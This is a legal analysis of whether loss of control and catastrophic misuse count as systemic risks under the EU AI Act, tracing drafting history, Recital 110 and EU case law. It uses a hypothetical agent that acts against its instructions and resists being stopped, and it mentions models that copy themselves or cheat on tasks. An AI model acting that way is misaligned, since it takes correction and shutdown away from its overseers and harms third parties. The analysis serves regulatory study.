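# Do loss of control and catastrophic misuse count as systemic risks under the EU AI Act?

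## What does the AI Act mean by a systemic risk, and what depends on it?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules depend on what an AI system is used for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk, from nine banned practices, such as social scoring, through high-risk uses, such as marking exams or scoring credit, to uses that carry few duties or none.

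Chapter V of the Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' products. The large language models behind chatbots are the typical example. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. Providers generally must produce documents, mainly technical documentation and a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and mitigate "systemic risks".

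The definition of "systemic risk" in Article 3(65) of the AI Act does not name two of the gravest dangers that people associate with very capable AI. One is that somebody uses a model to build a weapon of mass destruction or mount an attack of similar scale. The other is that humans lose control of the model. Both appear in Recital 110 of the Act's preamble and in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary rulebook for providers. Whether they legally count as systemic risks depends on how one reads Article 3(65).

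The European Commission, the EU's executive, is the only body that can enforce Chapter V against providers. It does so through its AI Office, and under Article 3(47) any reference in the Act to the AI Office means the Commission. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office can now request information, ask for access to a model to test it, require measures that reduce a risk, impose fines, and request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

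### The sentence in Article 3(65)

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the official wording. Article 3(2) defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A danger can therefore be a risk before it has hurt anybody, and a very grave harm can be a serious risk even at a low probability. Article 3(65) defines the narrower term "systemic risk".

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities, under Article 3(64), are those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which give its interpretation of Chapter V, the European Commission says that this is not a fixed level of capability and expects it to change as models improve. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh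 (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that a model can then drop out of the class merely because newer ones have overtaken it, even though it is just as dangerous as before. The word "specific" is even harder to interpret, because it could mean that weaker models must not pose the risk at all, or only that stronger models pose it to a markedly greater degree.

The risk must also be one "having a significant impact on the Union market", that is, on the EU's internal market. This is an odd condition to attach to a danger of mass death, and it has a history: systemic risk began as a term of financial regulation, for failures that spread from bank to bank. Article 3(65) allows two causes for the market impact. It may come about because of "their reach", most naturally the reach of the models, which is a matter of how many people and firms use them. Or it may come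 about because of negative effects, "actual or reasonably foreseeable", on any of five interests:

- public health
- safety
- public security
- fundamental rights
- "the society as a whole"

Finally, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's provider through the firms that build on the model to the people who use the finished products. The word "can" means that the risk only has to be capable of spreading this way, so a provider cannot rule it out by pointing out that nothing has spread yet.

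A systemic risk must meet all three requirements: a link to high-impact capabilities, an impact on the market and the capacity to spread. The definition offers alternatives only between reach and negative effects, and among the five interests. Hacker and colleagues condense it into significance, specificity and propagation, and under significance they list the protected interests but not the market. Later in the same paper, they accept that the wording requires a separate showing of market impact. This is the better reading of the grammar, because the interests come after "due to" and so explain how a risk might affect the market. Taken literally, the definition would not cover a threat to public security that had no effect on the market.

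### Which models the rules cover

The definition matters at two points, the first of which is the decision whether a model comes under the stricter rules. The text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated after the Act was amended in July 2026, gives two ways this can happen. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides, based on criteria in an annex to the Act, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission gives the number of users and access to tools as examples of these criteria.

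Nobody can measure "high-impact capabilities" directly, so Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps such as additions and multiplications). According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it. Developers plan their computing use well ahead, and the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. A firm that plans a run of 3 × 10^25 operations should therefore notify the Commission before it trains the model.

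Along with its notification, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of "its specific characteristics". The European Commission distinguishes two ways of doing this. The provider can dispute the presumption, for example by using benchmark results to try to show that the model is not among the most advanced. The burden of proof is then on the provider, whose arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question. Or the provider can accept that the model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it still presents no systemic risks. In this second kind of argument, the provider cannot rely on safeguards it has built or plans to build, because in the Commission's view the model still poses the risks and the safeguards are the way to manage them. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments.

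Hacker and colleagues instead read Articles 3(65) and 51 together and conclude that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and actually exhibit systemic risk. Otherwise, they argue, the class would include an advanced model whose near-perfect guardrails keep it from doing harm. Article 52(2) partly supports their reading, because it presupposes that an advanced model can be free of systemic risk. But it treats that as an exception for the provider to prove. On guardrails, the Commission's position is more convincing, because people can remove or get around them, and a model that is safe only while its guardrails hold needs continuing supervision.

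For the largest models, the definition probably decides little at this stage. A provider who claims that its model presents no systemic risk has to rule out every candidate risk. Even if weapons and loss of control did not count, it would still have to rule out disinformation, discrimination and others. The definition would matter more if Article 3(65) were read so narrowly that hardly any danger qualified. Hacker and colleagues point out that older models can also support disinformation and discrimination campaigns, so a strict reading of "specific" could exclude those dangers as well. Almost any provider could then use a way out that the legislators meant for exceptional cases, which is a reason to distrust such a reading.

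### What a covered provider must look for

The definition matters more once a model is in the class, because it also determines which dangers the provider must address. Article 55(1), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires the provider to evaluate the model to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". Both duties use the definition in Article 3(65), so Article 55 does not require the provider to look for or reduce dangers that fall outside that definition.

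The provider of a covered model must also report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity, and these duties do not depend on the definition in the same way. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its results, which include a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A narrow reading of Article 3(65) would therefore have the odd result that a provider must report a catastrophe its model contributed to, but had no duty to check beforehand whether the model could contribute to one.

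Fines also depend on the definition. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. For a firm with a turnover of EUR 20 billion, that is EUR 600 million. The Commission may impose a fine only if the provider infringed the Act intentionally or negligently, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase it. A provider does not infringe the Act by failing to test for a danger outside the definition, so the Commission cannot fine it for that. It could still fine the provider for refusing access to the model or supplying misleading information. Criminal law and civil liability rules would also apply, but mostly after the harm, whereas Article 55 is meant to make providers look for the danger in advance.

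### Which text counts for how much

Four kinds of text are relevant to the question, and they differ in legal force. The Act's articles, including Article 3(65), are binding. The recitals are the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, where the legislators explained what they were doing. Judges use them to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot create a duty that no article contains.

The Guidelines rank below both. The European Commission states in them that they do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They still matter because the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A provider that disagrees with them can ignore them, but it would probably face a dispute with the Commission.

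The Code ranks last as a guide to what the Act means. Experts drafted it, providers choose whether to sign it, and it describes measures by which a signatory can show that it complies. Under Article 55(2), a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Hacker and colleagues write that signatories enjoy a presumption of conformity, but Article 55 attaches that presumption to European harmonised standards, which are formal technical standards with a higher status than a code. Signing can still help a provider that faces a fine, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

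In daily practice, the order of influence is nearly the reverse of the order of legal force. Most of the providers concerned have signed the Code, which lists four risks that signatories must always assess, including weapons and loss of control. That list affects what they test more than the wording of Article 3(65) does. The order of legal force starts to matter when a provider refuses to test for something and the Commission wants to compel it to.

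### The two dangers, and two invented cases

In the Code, loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Misalignment, which people often confuse with loss of control, is a model's tendency to act against what its makers or users intend. It is one possible cause of loss of control, but either can occur without the other. For example, a misaligned model may cheat on a task and still be easy to switch off, and humans might lose control of a model that is doing exactly what a malicious user told it to do. Catastrophic misuse means that people use a model to cause mass casualties or comparable damage, especially with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or large cyber-attacks.

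Two invented cases keep these dangers apart.

In Case A, which concerns misuse, a provider releases a model in the EU that is among the most advanced and took more than 10^25 operations to train. A small group wants to kill many people but lacks the expertise. Over several months, the group asks the model questions, and the answers help it work towards a biological weapon. Without the model, the group would have failed or given up. The model did what its users asked, and the provider could have changed it or switched it off at any time.

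Case B concerns loss of control. Another provider releases a model of the same class. A customer runs it as an agent, meaning that it uses software tools to carry out a long task by itself. Partway through, it begins to act against its instructions. The customer and the provider both try to stop it, but neither can do so reliably. By the time it stops, it has damaged the computer systems of firms that had nothing to do with the task, though no person intended this.

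Article 51 covers both models, so the remaining dispute is whether Article 55 required the provider to look for this danger before the release and keep looking afterwards. That question arises in Case A even if the group never used its weapon, because a risk under Article 3(2) exists before the harm does. We don't know where the victims are, or whether the group or the customer reached the model directly or through another firm's product. Either point could change the answer, because Article 3(65) refers to the Union market and the value chain.

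## Why are weapons and loss of control named in the preamble and not in the definition?

Weapons and loss of control do not appear in the versions of the systemic risk definition from 28 November 2023, 6 December 2023, 26 January 2024 or 13 March 2024, so the negotiators do not seem to have included them and later taken them out.

Part of the explanation is that Article 3(65) lists the interests that a risk may harm, such as public health, and leaves open how the harm comes about. Disinformation, discrimination and industrial accidents are missing from it too. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, observes that the article appears to list systemic risks exhaustively, though "society as a whole" may make the list open-ended in practice. Even if the list is closed, a danger it doesn't name can still harm one of the listed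 interests. The absence of weapons and loss of control from Article 3(65) is therefore weak evidence that the legislators wanted to exclude them.

Recital 110 lists ways harm can come about, including weapons and loss of control. How strongly this supports counting them as systemic risks depends on where the list came from and what legal effect EU courts give recitals.

### How the definition took shape

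The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament each added some. *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a Council note of 28 November that prepared the last round of negotiations, compares the two sets of rules. The Council's Article 4b covered general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses. Parliament's Article 28b, from June 2023, put duties on the makers of "foundation models" (roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models) that applied before anyone built the models into a product.

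Article 28b would have required these providers to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It did not mention weapons. Its closest reference to loss of control was a requirement for an appropriate level of "corrigibility", meaning roughly that people can correct the model. The article applied to all foundation models, with no special class for the most advanced.

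The November note proposed such a class as a compromise. It defined a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities that could seriously harm products, services, capital and "the society as a whole", including through risks to public health, public policy and "national security". A neighbouring definition justified the class on the grounds that the outputs of such models "may not be known and understood" when providers develop and release them. This concern about unpredictable models is related to loss of control, but that wording was gone a week later.

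France, Germany and Italy did not support the compromise on foundation models that Spain proposed as chair of the Council, according to Agence Europe's *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models*. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes the question of whether to regulate the providers of these models as one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied in the negotiations. The definition's wording is awkward, probably in part because people had to write it quickly.

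The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a negotiating paper dated 6 December, contains a definition close to the final one. This definition replaces "national security" with "public security", most likely because the negotiators were keeping national security out of the Act altogether. It also adds safety and fundamental rights to the list of interests and drops the word "including", which makes the list look closed.

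The paper also suggests where the market condition came from. In the November draft, "a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" was a separate test for deciding which models belonged in the class, not part of the definition of systemic risk. The draft presumed that a model met this test once it was available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. By 6 December, the test had been removed from the classification article and the same words had been added to the definition. The phrase makes sense as a test for popular models, but it fits badly as a condition that every danger has to meet, including a biological weapon, and nothing in either paper suggests that anybody considered how it would apply to one.

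### From "and" to "or"

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note of 26 January, contains the resulting text and keeps the definition from 6 December. A systemic risk must affect the market significantly "due to its reach, and with actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on the five interests, so the January text joined reach and negative effects with "and".

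In the position Parliament adopted on 13 March 2024, which the Council of the European Union circulated afterwards, the market impact may arise "due to their reach, or due to actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". The Act as published has the same wording. Neither version includes a reason for the change. Under the January note, the text was subject to revision by lawyer-linguists, who check the legal language of EU laws, so the change may date from that revision. It altered the substance of the law, which lawyer-linguists are not supposed to do.

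Under the January wording, a risk had to affect the market through the model's reach and also threaten one of the interests. If the provider in Case A had licensed its model to only a handful of firms, and the group had got access through one of them, the provider could have argued that the model had almost no reach, so the danger of a biological weapon fell outside the definition. This argument fails under the adopted wording, because the impact on the market may come from the harm to public health. The change also matters in Case B, where a single customer was running the agent that did the damage.

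The January text had "its reach", which could have meant the reach of the risk rather than of the model. A pandemic has a wide reach, so there was still a possible reply to the provider. The adopted text has "their reach", which points to the models.

The adopted definition covers every risk that the January definition covered, and some others. Parliament voted on the word "or" and the Act contains it, so a provider would have only a weak argument that an unexplained edit at the end of the process cannot have widened the law and that "or" should be read as "and".

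### What recital 110 contains

The recital first appears in the paper of 6 December, directly below the definition and under the heading "Clarifying recital – systemic risk". The proposals of 28 November contained nothing similar. The official text published by the European Commission differs only slightly from that first version.

It opens with a description that the legislators give in their own name. Systemic risks "include, but are not limited to" actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects relating to:

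- major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, and serious consequences for public health and safety
- democratic processes, and public and economic security
- the dissemination of illegal, false or discriminatory content

A successful biological attack would have serious consequences for public health, so Case A fits this description without any reference to weapons. Case B might count as a major accident or a disruption of a critical sector, depending on which firms the agent hit.

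According to the preamble, the risk increases with the model's capabilities and reach. It also depends on misuse, reliability, the model's level of autonomy, its access to tools, how the provider releases it, and whether people can remove its guardrails. The agent in Case B was dangerous because of its autonomy and access to tools.

The recital then turns to what "international approaches have so far identified", and this is where weapons and loss of control appear. Nearly all of the wording comes from two documents that were about five weeks old. One is the G7's voluntary code for developers of advanced AI, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan), dated 30 October 2023 (European Commission, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*, 2023). The other is *The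 Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which 28 countries and the EU agreed at a summit in Britain on 1 and 2 November.

| Danger in recital 110 | Source | Difference from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse, and unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent | Bletchley Declaration | None |
| CBRN risks, such as lower barriers to developing or using weapons | Hiroshima code | No mention of non-state actors |
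| Offensive cyber capabilities | Hiroshima code | No reminder that these can also serve defence |
| Interaction and tool use, such as control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure | Hiroshima code | No longer under the label of health and safety |
| Models that copy themselves or train other models | Hiroshima code | None |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | Hiroshima code | No mention of breaches of other laws |
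| Disinformation and harm to privacy, with threats to democratic values and human rights | Hiroshima code | Reordered |
| A chain reaction that affects up to an entire city, field of activity or community | Hiroshima code | None |

The recital even repeats a punctuation error from the Hiroshima code, which refers to weapons "development, design acquisition, or use" without a comma after "design".

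These sources support the weapons danger more strongly than loss of control. The CBRN passage describes Case A almost exactly, because the model lowered the kind of barrier it mentions for the group. Loss of control depends on a single phrase from Bletchley. The Hiroshima code lists related risks such as self-replication but not loss of control itself, so without the Bletchley phrase the recital would not mention human control at all.

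That phrase is also vaguer than the Code's definition of loss of control, and "issues of control" could mean something milder. It covers only control problems that are unintended and related to alignment. Case B meets both conditions, since the agent acts against its instructions, nobody wanted it to, and nobody can reliably stop it. If a malicious user had told the agent to resist being switched off, the problem would be intentional, but the half of the phrase on intentional misuse would cover it.

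The Bletchley Declaration may have influenced the binding text too. It describes frontier models as those whose capabilities "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities in nearly the same terms, and that definition was already in the draft of 28 November, less than four weeks after the summit. The similarity could be a coincidence. If it isn't, the legislators used the declaration's description of frontier models to define which capabilities count, and put its account of the risks in the recital.

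### Did the legislators adopt the list or only report it?

A provider who did not want to test for loss of control would stress the words "international approaches have so far identified". On this reading, the legislators were reporting what other bodies had written. Their own list, which begins with "include", contains neither weapons nor loss of control, and they could easily have added both if they had wanted them to count. The words "so far" also suggest that the international list is provisional, and the international approaches are said to have identified only a "need to pay attention". This echoes the Hiroshima code, under which developers are to "devote attention" to the risks "as appropriate".

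On the other hand, the passage begins with "In particular", which ties it to the systemic risks just described. The drafters called the recital a clarification in their December heading. According to the January note, the negotiators spent that month aligning the recitals with the agreed articles, and they left the list almost unchanged. They had already edited it, for example by leaving out the remark about defensive uses of cyber capabilities. These documents were also not foreign in any strong sense, since the EU was a party to the Bletchley Declaration and takes part in the G7.

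The recital's reporting style is weaker evidence than it seems that the legislators were only relaying other people's concerns. Under the EU institutions' own drafting guide, recitals should not contain normative provisions, so descriptive language is to be expected there. The argument from attribution would also apply to discrimination and disinformation, which appear in the same passage, yet nobody seriously argues that the legislators were merely reporting those.

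The better reading is that the legislators adopted the list as examples of what a provider should consider, since they put it in a paragraph that explains systemic risk. But not every instance of a listed danger is necessarily a systemic risk. The recital states that models "could pose" such risks, and a particular danger still has to meet the conditions in Article 3(65).

### The link to Article 56(1)

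Article 56(1), a binding provision, also uses the phrase "international approaches". It requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, taking those approaches into account.

In the draft of 28 November, the phrase "international approaches" was part of a duty on providers to engage with the Commission on drawing up codes. In the paper of 6 December, it became part of an instruction to the AI Office. That paper was also the first to include the recital listing the dangers, which the drafters probably meant to indicate what they understood by "international approaches". If so, the AI Office was following the Act when it drew on the Bletchley and Hiroshima documents, and nobody can fairly object that these have no place in EU law.

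However, Article 56(1) only requires the AI Office, not providers, to take international approaches into account in codes of practice, and the Office doesn't have to follow them. The article can't widen the definition in Article 3(65), so a danger that falls outside that definition doesn't become a systemic risk just because an international declaration mentions it.

The recital's list is tied to the autumn of 2023, but Article 56(1) requires the AI Office to consider later international documents as well. Those documents may describe loss of control in firmer or weaker terms than the Bletchley Declaration.

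### What a recital can and cannot do

EU laws have recitals because the EU treaties require legislators to state their reasons. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Casa Fleischhandels* (Case 215/88, 1989) that a recital may help to interpret a rule but cannot itself be one. In *Nilsson* (C-162/97, 1998), it held that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the act's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (C-136/04, 2005), it added that nobody can rely on a preamble to interpret a provision in a way clearly contrary to its wording.

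The word "clearly" matters because a recital can help a court choose between two readings of an article, but it cannot change an article whose wording allows only one.

Article 3(65) is worded broadly enough for a recital to help interpret it. It requires negative effects on interests such as safety, public security or society as a whole, and does not restrict what may cause them. Reading it to include damage by an agent that nobody can stop is not contrary to that wording, let alone clearly contrary. A court can use recital 110 to conclude that the legislators meant to include this sort of damage.

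The recital cannot remove any of the other conditions in the definition. If the agent in Case B had wrecked only its own customer's computers, this would still be an issue of control relating to alignment with human intent, as in the recital. But it would hardly have a significant impact on the Union market, and the Commission could not use the recital to waive that condition. Nor could it use the recital to waive the requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Statements from outside the Act, including the letter that several of the negotiators sent to the Commission in March 2025, have even less legal effect.

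The recital matters more for loss of control than for weapons. Without it, the case for covering weapons would be nearly as strong, because a weapon that kills thousands of people harms public health on any view. The case for covering loss of control would be considerably weaker. A provider could argue that the legislators had in mind harms that people cause with AI, and that a model acting against everyone's wishes was too speculative a danger for them to have considered. Because the preamble includes "unintended issues of control", that argument is very hard to make.

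## Do these dangers threaten "public security" or "society as a whole"?

Recital 110 can help a court interpret Article 3(65), but it cannot extend the definition to a danger that harms none of the five interests the article lists. A biological weapon plainly harms at least one of them. Loss of control is a harder case, because an agent that nobody can stop does not always hurt anyone.

The two broadest interests on the list are public security and society as a whole. The Act defines neither. The Court of Justice has been interpreting "public security" since the 1980s, but there is no comparable line of cases on "the society as a whole".

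### What EU judges mean by public security

The EU treaties guarantee the free movement of goods, people, services and capital, but let member states restrict it for a few reasons, including public security. The leading case is *Campus Oil* (Case 72/83, 1984). Ireland made importers of petroleum products buy part of their supplies from the country's only refinery at a fixed price. The government argued that it had to keep the refinery in business to ensure a constant supply of fuel.

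According to Koutrakos's *Public Security Exceptions and EU Free Movement Law*, the Court accepted that Ireland could rely on public security because a country's institutions, its essential public services and "even the survival of its inhabitants" depend on petroleum. But the Court did not allow Ireland to make importers buy more than the minimum needed to avoid harm to those services and the population.

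In Ireland's case, a fuel shortage was enough to engage public security even though no enemy had caused it. This matters for Case B, where no person intended the damage.

In 1995, the Court applied the concept of public security to dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. According to Koutrakos, it held in *Leifer* that a state may refuse an export licence if the goods are objectively suitable for military use, depending on circumstances such as the political situation in the destination country. The exporter's intentions were not decisive. An AI model that can help with both vaccines and weapons raises a similar problem, although its provider sells answers rather than a physical product.

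The fullest statement comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Land Baden-Württemberg v Panagiotis Tsakouridis* (2010). A German court had sentenced Mr Tsakouridis, a Greek national born in Germany, to six and a half years in prison for dealing drugs as part of an organised group, and the authorities wanted to expel him. If he had the protection that EU law gives after ten years' residence, they could do so only on "imperative grounds of public security". A court in Stuttgart had ruled for him because he did not threaten the existence of the state or the survival of the population. On appeal, a higher German court asked the Court of Justice whether "public security" was that narrow.

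The Court replied that public security covers both a state's internal and its external security. Drawing on its earlier judgments, including *Campus Oil*, it listed several things that may affect public security:

- a threat to the functioning of institutions and essential public services
- a threat to the survival of the population
- a serious disturbance to foreign relations or to the peaceful coexistence of nations
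- a risk to military interests

The Court of Justice of the European Union added that organised drug dealing could also qualify if it became intense enough to threaten "the calm and physical security of the population as a whole" or of a large part of it. The threshold is therefore high, but a danger can meet it without threatening the state's existence. Advocate General Yves Bot, who advised the judges on the case, had proposed in his opinion that public security should also cover serious threats to a fundamental interest of society. The Court reached a similar result for drug dealing, but it relied on the physical danger to the population.

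The Court built up a list of threats to public security in cases on oil, exports and military service, then used it to interpret a directive on where EU citizens may live. It would probably use the same list for Article 3(65), although none of these cases concerned a law like the AI Act, and Koutrakos stresses that the meaning of public security can vary with the context.

The difference in context also makes it easier for the Commission to show a threat to public security. In the free movement cases, states invoke public security to justify restricting a basic freedom, and Koutrakos describes the Court's concept as narrow and its application as exceptional. In Article 3(65), public security is one of the things that providers must protect. A danger grave enough to justify an exception to the treaties should also be grave enough under the Act. A provider could reply that the Act restricts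 its own freedom to do business, so the Court should be just as strict, but Case A would meet that standard too.

If the group in Case A released a contagious agent, it would threaten the survival of part of the population and the hospitals treating them. If it instead used a toxin to kill ten people in one building, the attack might not meet the *Tsakouridis* standard. The provider could not rely on this, however, because Article 55 applies before anyone knows what the group will do, and a risk assessment has to include the worse outcomes.

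Large cyber-attacks meet the standard without any deaths. An attack that shuts down a region's electricity or its hospitals threatens essential public services directly.

The Act also seems to connect public security with crime. Article 3(46) defines law enforcement to include preventing threats to public security, so a provider could hardly argue that public security has nothing to do with what criminals do with its model.

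### Does the national security exclusion remove weapons?

The drafts show that the negotiators replaced "national security" with "public security" in the definition. A provider might use this change to argue that a terrorist attack with a biological weapon threatens national security, and that the Act leaves national security to the member states.

The argument has some support in the case law. In *La Quadrature du Net* (Case C-511/18, 2020), a case about the retention of phone and internet data, the Court ranked national security above public security and gave terrorism as an example of a threat to national security. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that the distinction between the two is also hard to apply in practice.

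The wording of the exclusion defeats the argument. Article 2(3), as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* page, protects member states' competences concerning national security. It also excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion therefore depends on the purpose for which a system is supplied or used, not on the kind of harm it might do. A group that wants to kill members of the public has no national security purpose. A duty on a private company to test its model also does not stop any government from protecting its own population.

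Public security also overlaps with national security. The Court includes external security and military interests in public security, so an attack by a foreign state can threaten both. Replacing "national security" with "public security" therefore probably removed very little from the definition.

The Act excludes a defence system only if it is used "exclusively" for defence. If a provider offers the same model to the public and to a defence ministry, the ministry's own system can fall outside the Act, but the provider keeps its duties under Chapter V because the model is still on the market for everybody else. *Risk without borders*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, likewise treats systems with both military and civilian uses as covered by the Act.

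The military exclusion is harder to apply to a model that a provider builds for one ministry and supplies to nobody else. The exclusion refers to AI systems, and the Act distinguishes these from general-purpose models, which become part of them. The European Commission's summary of the Act likewise includes both systems and models in the research exemption but only systems in the military one. Read literally, the Act would exempt the ministry's system but still require the provider to comply for the model. A court would probably avoid this result, because the reasons Recital 24 gives for the exclusion apply to the model as much as to the system. Those reasons are that a treaty article reserves national security to the member states and that defence policy is subject to public international law. Cases A and B don't raise this problem, since both providers sell to ordinary customers.

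### Where public health and safety overlap

Case A does not depend on harm to public security, because a deliberate epidemic also harms public health and the safety of the people it infects, and harm to any one of these interests is enough for Article 3(65). EU laws often list these interests side by side, as the residence directive in *Tsakouridis* does with public security and public health, and one event can harm several of them.

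A Commission press release on the Code, quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites easier development of chemical or biological weapons as an example of a risk to fundamental rights and safety. Loss of control appears separately in the same sentence, after an "or". A press release has no legal force, but the wording suggests that the Commission found it easier to say which interest weapons harm than which interest loss of control harms.

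The Elcano Royal Institute appears to take the opposite view on weapons. It tested the Act against nine kinds of malicious use and found that four, including biological and chemical weapons, receive no direct coverage. However, it counted a danger as directly covered only if the Act deals with it by name, and it accepts that the general duties on models with systemic risk apply. It explains the gap by noting that making such weapons was already a crime. That law applies to the group in Case A but hardly to the provider, which has not made a weapon.

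The institute puts "intentional rogue AIs" in the same category, meaning autonomous systems that somebody releases with destructive goals. This scenario is closer to Case A than to Case B because a person wants the harm.

The word "safety" matters more in Case B, where nobody has died. Article 3(65) doesn't put "public" before it, as it does before "health" and "security", and the Act seems to use the word broadly. Under Article 3(14), a safety component is one whose failure endangers "the health and safety of persons or property". If safety covers property, then an agent that wrecks the computer systems of unrelated firms harms safety. But few people would say that an agent had endangered anybody's safety if it deleted some files that the firms restored from backups the next morning.

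The case for a threat to public security would be stronger if the firms ran power stations, water supplies or hospitals. *Campus Oil* would then apply almost directly, because essential public services would be at risk and the Court did not require the threat to come from an enemy. If the firms sold furniture, public security would be irrelevant. The provider would still have to consider in advance where an agent with those tools could do damage, and a lucky outcome would not reduce the risk that existed beforehand.

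### Does "the society as a whole" have a settled meaning?

The systemic risk rules in two related EU laws, both described by Hacker and colleagues, offer little help in interpreting "society as a whole". The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, lists specific categories of systemic risk, such as illegal content and negative effects on elections and public security. The regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches over the financial system, refers to serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy. Neither law uses the phrase "society as a whole". The directive in *Tsakouridis* refers to "the fundamental interests of society", but only to describe how serious a threat must be before a state can expel somebody.

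People who work with the Code paraphrase the words differently. For example, ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, summarises the fifth interest as "societal well-being", which would cover much more than threats to society as a whole.

Lawyers often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. Read this way, "society as a whole" would cover only harms that resemble damage to health, safety, security or rights. There are good reasons to read the phrase with some restraint. A provider can face a heavy fine, so it should be able to work out what the law expects of it. And if the phrase covered every harm, the drafters would not have needed to list the other four interests.

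However, in the draft of 28 November 2023, "society as a whole" was part of the main description of systemic risk and the more specific interests followed as examples, so the phrase did not begin as a leftover category. Even if the phrase is read broadly, the other four interests remain useful because they can protect individuals, whereas "society as a whole" requires harm to society collectively.

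On the most convincing reading, "society as a whole" covers any kind of harm, but only if the harm is large in scale. If a model helps fraudsters rob a thousand people, society as a whole is probably not harmed. If fraud becomes so common that people stop trusting online payments, society suffers a harm beyond the victims' individual losses. Hacker and colleagues propose similar criteria for systemic risk in general: the scale of the damage, collective harms that exceed the sum of individual ones, irreversibility, and connections that let damage spread. These criteria come from fields such as finance and climate policy and have no legal force in the Act, but they give "as a whole" a workable meaning.

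Case A meets this standard if the weapon is contagious or the casualties are large. "Society as a whole" is also the only one of the five interests that could cover a situation in which humans have lost control but nobody has yet been hurt.

### Is loss of control a harm, or a cause of one?

Article 3(2) defines risk by the probability and severity of a harm, so a risk must involve a harm. Death and disease obviously qualify, but loss of control, as the Code defines it, is a state of affairs. Either that state is itself a harm to society, or it is a source of risk and anyone calling it a systemic risk has to identify the harm that would follow.

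There is a respectable argument that losing control of AI systems is a harm in itself. Under Recital 5 of the Act, harm can be immaterial, and it can be societal as well as physical, psychological or economic. If a small group seized power in a country without violence, people would agree that society had suffered a serious harm, whatever the new rulers did next. A society that could no longer correct or switch off the systems running its banks and public services would have lost a similar power to govern itself. *Tsakouridis* could also support this argument, because that society's institutions would no longer function as they should.

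However, this describes only the extreme case. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish degrees of loss of control by severity and duration. At the lower end, it is hard to see any harm. A customer who can't stop an agent for ten minutes on an isolated test computer has lost control in the Code's sense, but society is unaffected. Anyone who wants to exclude that case has to ask what the agent could have done in those ten minutes, which again treats loss of control as a cause of harm.

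The rest of the Act also treats failures of AI as causes of harm. Its definition of a serious incident separates the malfunction from the harm that it "directly or indirectly leads to", and does not list loss of control among those harms. Even in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the entry for loss of control begins with "risks from humans losing the ability" to direct, modify or shut down a model. The word "from" suggests that the lost ability is the source of the risk.

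Providers must still test for loss of control if it is treated as a source of systemic risk, because the duty in Article 55 extends to the sources of systemic risks. If an uncontrollable agent could cut off a region's electricity, the harm is to public security, and the provider has to address its possible causes, including a failure of the provider's own means of stopping the agent.

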